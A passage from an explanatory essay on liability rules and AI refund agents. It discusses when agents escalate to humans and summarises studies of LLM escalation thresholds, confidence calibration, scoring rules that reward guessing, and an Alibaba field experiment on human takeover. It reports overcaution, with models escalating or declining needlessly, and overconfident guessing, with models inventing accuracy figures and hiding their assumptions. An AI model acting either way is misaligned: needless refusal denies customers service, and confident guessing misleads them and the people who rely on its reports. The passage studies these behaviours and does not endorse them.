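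In the worked example, a retailer that paid the full $40 for each referral never referred too many questions under loss-based strict liability. But an employee decides when the retailer's agent should refer. If that employee gets a reprimand for every wrong refusal and never hears about needless questions, the employee's safest choice is to have the agent refer almost everything, since the retailer pays for the manager's time. A company that bears the right costs can therefore still refer too much if it judges its staff by only one kind of mistake.

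The Italian case suggests a remedy. The retailer could promise not to discipline an employee merely because the agent settled a question it should have referred, provided that the employee had recorded a sensible reason for the setting. For example, the employee might write that the agent may settle split deliveries worth less than $20 because asking costs $40, which a reviewer could check later. The CJEU limited judges' liability to protect their independence, which the retailer's staff don't have or need, but staff would also have less need to pass on a decision if they could defend it as reasonable.

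The promise shouldn't cover an employee who ignores the results. If the recorded reason for a setting is that the agent is right 95% of the time, but samples show 80%, the employee should change the setting.

The Dutch experience suggests that the retailer should also tell its staff what a useful referral looks like, because banks that hear only about the reports they failed to file have much less to learn from. The manager could return needless questions with a note explaining why the agent should have settled them, and the employee could add those examples to the agent's instructions.

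Takáts's warning about diluted information also applies, because too many referrals can leave more wrong readings uncorrected as well as cost more. In the worked example, an agent that refers its 200 least certain questions sends the manager 56 that it would have got wrong, or 28%. If it refers all 1,000, it sends 72 such questions, or about 7%. A manager who finds that the agent was right 93% of the time may start approving its readings without much thought. If the manager then catches only half of the mistakes, 36 customers lose money, compared with 16 if the agent had referred only the 200 and the manager had read each one carefully.

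In Takáts's model, reports to the government lose their value because a bank can't say how suspicious each transaction is. But the retailer's refund agent can send the manager both possible dates, the clause it applied and its confidence, so the manager can start with the most doubtful questions. This helps only if the agent's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong.

A recorded ruling on a question of meaning also covers every later order, whereas a bank that reports one suspicious customer still has to consider the next. A burst of questions soon after launch is therefore not a sign of defensive referral. If the agent is still asking about split deliveries six months later, either nobody recorded the answer or somebody is afraid to let the agent use it.

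A retailer could test for defensive referral much as Gara and colleagues studied inspections. It could introduce a penalty for missed referrals in its kitchen department but not in its furniture department, and compare how referrals change in each. It would also count how often the manager corrected the agent's reading.

The retailer should look at how often the manager corrects the additional referrals, not the average across all referrals. Suppose the penalty makes the kitchen department's agent refer the 0.95 group from the worked example as well as the two lowest groups, while the furniture department's referrals stay the same. If a referral costs a tenth as much as a mistake, the additional referrals aren't worthwhile, because the manager corrects only 5% of them. The kitchen department's referrals still seem worthwhile on average because the manager corrects 16.5% of them overall.

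## Whether AI agents respond to the cost of a wrong answer

The employee who sets the refund agent's referral threshold can lose a bonus for setting it badly, but the agent has nothing to lose. It pays no damages, so a judgment against the retailer doesn't change how it reads "delivery" until the retailer or the developer intervenes. The retailer can rewrite the agent's instructions, have the refund software send certain cases to the manager, or switch to another model. The developer can change the training rewards.

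The worked example assumed that a retailer facing a $400 loss could simply get an agent that asks whenever it is less than 90% confident. Experiments on language models suggest that some ways of changing when an agent asks work much better than others.

### Eight models and a chance to escalate

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on records of what people had done. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. In the first turn of each conversation, the model made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. In the second and last turn, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

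In most runs, the prompt included a clue about the odds, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The researchers compared cases with different odds to estimate each model's implied threshold, which is the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

The thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%, and two Qwen3.5 models differed by 25 percentage points.

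In these runs, nobody told the models what a mistake would cost, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But a retailer gets the default threshold of whichever model it buys. If the refund agent had GPT-5-mini's threshold, it would settle a question itself at 60% confidence, accepting an expected loss of $160 to save $40. With Llama 3.3 70B's threshold, it would send the manager questions that hardly anyone needs to ask.

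The researchers also removed the clue and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition (66%). The method is indirect, since a model might escalate less without the clue for reasons other than confidence.

GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but the inferred figure was up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. A retailer that checked only the average would think its agent was well calibrated, but no single threshold would suit both kinds of question.

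### Telling the agent what a mistake costs

The easiest way to respond to a liability rule is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. They then counted how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

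| Model and reasoning setting | Cost not stated | Cost stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no extended reasoning | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, extended reasoning | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 64.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 73.2% | 87.1% |

The left-hand column understates the models' performance, because the researchers scored them against a 75% threshold that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The small gain in the first row is more informative, because Qwen3.5-9B was given the cost ratio and the odds and still chose little better than before unless it could reason through the problem first. Even the best combination got about one decision in eight wrong. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

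Models also respond weakly to stated penalties in other tests. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on difficult exam questions. The models kept answering, and their scores fell well below zero. Their stated confidence hardly moved, so the higher penalty hadn't made them worse at judging their own answers, but they failed to act on that judgment. According to the summary of this work in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), results improved when the researchers applied a threshold to the stated confidence afterwards.

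A retailer can do the same. The agent reports its confidence, and the refund software sends the case to the manager if the figure is below 90%. The model cannot ignore the threshold because the software applies it, but the result still depends on how accurate the reported confidence is.

The wording of the choice between answering and declining can affect a model's behavior more than the stakes do. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes one experiment in which models responded far more to a reward for declining than to a penalty for being wrong. In another, an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama-3-8B answer a sharply lower share of questions. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when instructed to answer whenever its confidence was above 10%. A badly worded prompt can therefore lead an agent that has no blame to avoid to refer questions needlessly.

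### Training the agent to do the sum

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples. Each example subtracted the accuracy given in the clue from 100% to get the error rate, multiplied that by the cost ratio, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model scored between 98.3% and 100% on every dataset and wording, including the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

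When the researchers removed the clue, the model's score fell to about 84% on the two datasets they tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. The made-up figure hardly matters when a mistake costs 50 times as much as a referral, because almost any doubt then justifies asking. When a mistake cost only four times as much, the model got just 48% to 68% of decisions right, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

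This is a serious limit for the refund agent, because it has no data on how often the returns manager accepts "first parcel" readings. A mistake in the refund case costs ten times as much as a referral. If the agent made up an accuracy of 80%, it would calculate that the expected cost of acting on its own reading is twice the cost of a referral, so it would ask. It would do the same with every question, including the obvious ones. To learn when to ask, it needs records of whether its earlier readings were right.

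### When the rule itself is unclear

The experiments above used predictions and exam questions with recorded answers. None of them required a model to decide what a rule meant, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The tests closest to the refund agent's situation use unclear policies or unclear questions.

In Cao's airline audit, models handled the same gap in the policy differently. The policy says passengers can't modify a basic economy flight, but not whether they may cancel it and book another. An agent that follows the letter of the rule might allow this, while one that follows its purpose would refuse. In one task, the answer key required a transfer to a human. Kimi-K2-Thinking transferred in all four runs, while GPT-5 transferred in two and booked a separate reservation in the other two.

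In a second task with the same gap, the answer key gave credit for changing the booking. Training an agent on these two keys would teach it to guess what the annotator wanted in each case, rather than to recognize that the clause was open and that somebody should decide what it meant.

The returns test by Borkakoty and colleagues suggests that the manner an agent is told to adopt also affects the outcome. Agents told to be "direct" refused the most returns, and those told to be "very helpful" refused the fewest. When they didn't refuse, the helpful agents gave a full refund, a partial refund or a referral, depending on the model. A retailer that asks for a friendlier tone may therefore unintentionally get a more generous reading of its policy.

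Clarifying the policy helped more reliably. Adding text that resolved the ambiguities raised the agents' average scores on every dimension. A separate version that imposed a fixed outcome did worse, partly because the outcome sometimes contradicted the agent's reasoning. Another language model did the scoring, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the result supports the view that the policy owner can often fix the problem more easily than the developer.

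Models also seldom mention that they have chosen a reading. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions with a missing reference, such as a question about "the company" that doesn't say which company. Of the models' 471 attempted answers, only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context. The models got 52% of these questions wrong, yet they hedged their wrong answers about as often as they hedged answers to fully specified questions. So an agent probably won't send the customer a note admitting its doubt unless the retailer requires it.

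By contrast, when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave six of their models moral dilemmas about a self-driving car, the models escalated between 68% and 100% of them. Only 16% of the conversations about unclear returns ended in a referral. The models, tasks and procedures all differed. The dilemmas included a separate turn for deciding whether to act or escalate, while a returns agent had to raise the possibility of escalating on its own, mid-conversation. A retailer could add such a turn before every refusal at little expense.

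The agents in these tests of unclear policies were never told the consequences of a wrong reading. The results show that models disagree and often proceed without asking, but not how much a penalty would change that.

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, also found that reasoning models changed a substantial share of their verdicts when asked to apply the same written policy again. They propose turning the policy into a program that sends narrow questions to small models and combines the answers in code. This makes the verdicts much more stable, but a stronger model labels the examples used to build the program. If that model counts from the first parcel, the program will do so for every customer, so the returns manager would have to check the unclear clauses before anyone used it.

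### Why exams reward guessing

Developers can also change how often a model asks by changing how they score it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with students who guess because a blank answer earns nothing. Kalai and his colleagues asked a model for his birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

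Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined used this scoring. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and declining earns none, so declining is never the best choice. A developer that wants to lead the rankings therefore has a reason to train a model that always answers.

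Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence target *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points.

This happens to match the refund example. Answering without asking the manager saves the $40 referral cost. A wrong answer also costs $400, for a net loss of $360, which is nine times the $40 saved by a right answer.

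Such a score encourages the model to decline, but doesn't improve its ability to predict when it is likely to be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains models on an equivalent rule, makes the same point. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains the model's confidence scores. It calculates the reward across many questions together, favouring scores that place right answers above the cut-off and wrong ones below it.

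Organizations also need different confidence targets. A model trained with a 9-point penalty would ask too often about $5 refunds and too rarely about a hospital's admission rules. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) tries to train one model that follows whatever target the user writes in the prompt. It describes an earlier attempt that failed, apparently because mixing targets from the whole range made training too noisy. Other researchers doubt that one model can serve every attitude to risk. A retailer that writes a 90% target in its instructions should therefore test whether the agent follows it.

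### Scoring rules as fault standards

A penalty for every wrong answer works like loss-based strict liability. The model loses 9 points for misreading the two-parcel rule, even if the misreading was reasonable, and gains 1 point for a lucky guess. Rewarding luck matters less in training than in court because the model faces the same kind of question thousands of times. At 85% accuracy, it gains an average of 0.85 points per question from lucky guesses and loses 1.35 from mistakes, so it gradually learns to ask.

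A negligence version would deduct the 9 points only if a careful agent would have asked. If the line is set accurately at 90% confidence, the model should refer the same questions as under strict scoring. But the incentive to improve accuracy on questions above the line would be weaker, because mistakes there carry no penalty. Raising accuracy on those questions from 95% to 99% adds 0.40 points per question to the average score under strict scoring, but only 0.04 under the negligence version. This parallels Shavell's argument that people neglect whatever the standard of care leaves out. The negligence version also requires someone to decide in advance which questions were open.

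If the developer penalized only flagrant errors, such as refusing a refund after reading a ruling that allows it, the model would learn to follow rulings. On a question without a ruling, a wrong answer would carry no penalty and a right answer would still earn a point, so the model should answer even at 10% confidence. Kalai and colleagues blame the same exam scoring rule for guessing. A manifest-error standard may be defensible for judging a retailer after the event, but used alone as a training reward, it would produce an agent that almost never asks about a rule whose meaning is unsettled.

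A developer can combine the penalties by deducting 9 points for an ordinary misreading and 50 for ignoring a ruling. The larger penalty shouldn't cause extra referrals on open questions as long as the model can tell whether a ruling applies.

Developers can also directly score the decision to ask, as breach-based strict liability would. They can write a policy with a deliberate gap, confirm that careful readers disagree about it, and mark the model down for settling the question instead of asking, even if it picks the answer the policy owner later chooses. This approach avoids the problem with Cao's answer keys but needs new test material, because Kalai and colleagues' scheme leaves out questions whose meaning depends on information missing from the prompt, such as their example of a user who asks about phones and means landlines. Their scheme also treats every error as equally serious.

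Corrections after testing can also help, but the agent has to treat a policy's text as possibly incomplete. According to *PolicyBank*, earlier memory systems treated the written policy as settled truth. They stored and repeated its literal reading, and almost never succeeded on tasks where the policy had gaps.

### What happens after a person takes over

The cost calculations assume that a referral fixes the problem. A field experiment at Alibaba suggests that a referral's success depends on when the person takes over. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer-service workers and about 680,000 chats on the Taobao shopping platform in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose which workers would supervise an AI agent. The agent handled only standardized issues, and a worker could take over at any point.

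On those issues, the agent made chats about a sixth shorter, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers were not measurably more likely to return with the same problem within a week. Chats that workers still handled alone became slightly faster and received slightly better ratings, apparently because workers could give them more attention.

The researchers then compared 11,069 chats that the agent had started with similar chats handled entirely by people.

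| Who took over, and why | Share of chats | Customers returning within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker, after software detected an issue beyond the agent's ability | 44% | No clear change | No clear change |
| A worker, after software detected frustration | 9% | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| A worker who stepped in before the software did | 12% | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
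| Nobody | 35% | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Intervention worked best for technical problems. The chats took longer than if a person had handled them from the start, but were about as good. After customers became frustrated, the chats took longer still and ended worse. The workers also seemed to try less hard, sending about nine messages instead of ten and offering fewer solutions.

The comparison in the table is weaker than the main experiment because Alibaba didn't randomly assign the reasons for taking over. The researchers matched chats on features such as the issue and the customer's history, but they couldn't match an angry customer with one who would have become just as angry with a human. Some of the 0.93-point fall may therefore be due to differences between the customers. Also, only 17% of all chats received a rating.

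Software or a worker, not the AI agent, decided when to escalate, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would escalate at the right times. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone had read a policy correctly. Customer ratings don't reliably reveal such errors, because a customer who is wrongly refused might give a low rating and never return, or might believe the refusal and give a high rating.

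An interpretive question is most like the technical problems in the first row if the agent raises it early. The refund agent can see both delivery dates as soon as it opens the order on 8 April. If it asks the manager then, the customer waits for one answer. If it refuses first and refers the case only when monitoring software detects an angry reply, the manager has to repair the conversation as well as interpret the rule. Customers who accepted the refusal politely never reach the manager.

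The manager also needs a reason to take the referral seriously. According to the paper, Alibaba paid workers a quality bonus for the chats they had to handle alone, but paid them only by volume for the standardized chats. The pay scheme can't fully explain the weaker effort with frustrated customers, because it also applied to technical problems. But if a retailer pays its manager by the number of questions cleared, the manager may approve some of the agent's readings quickly.
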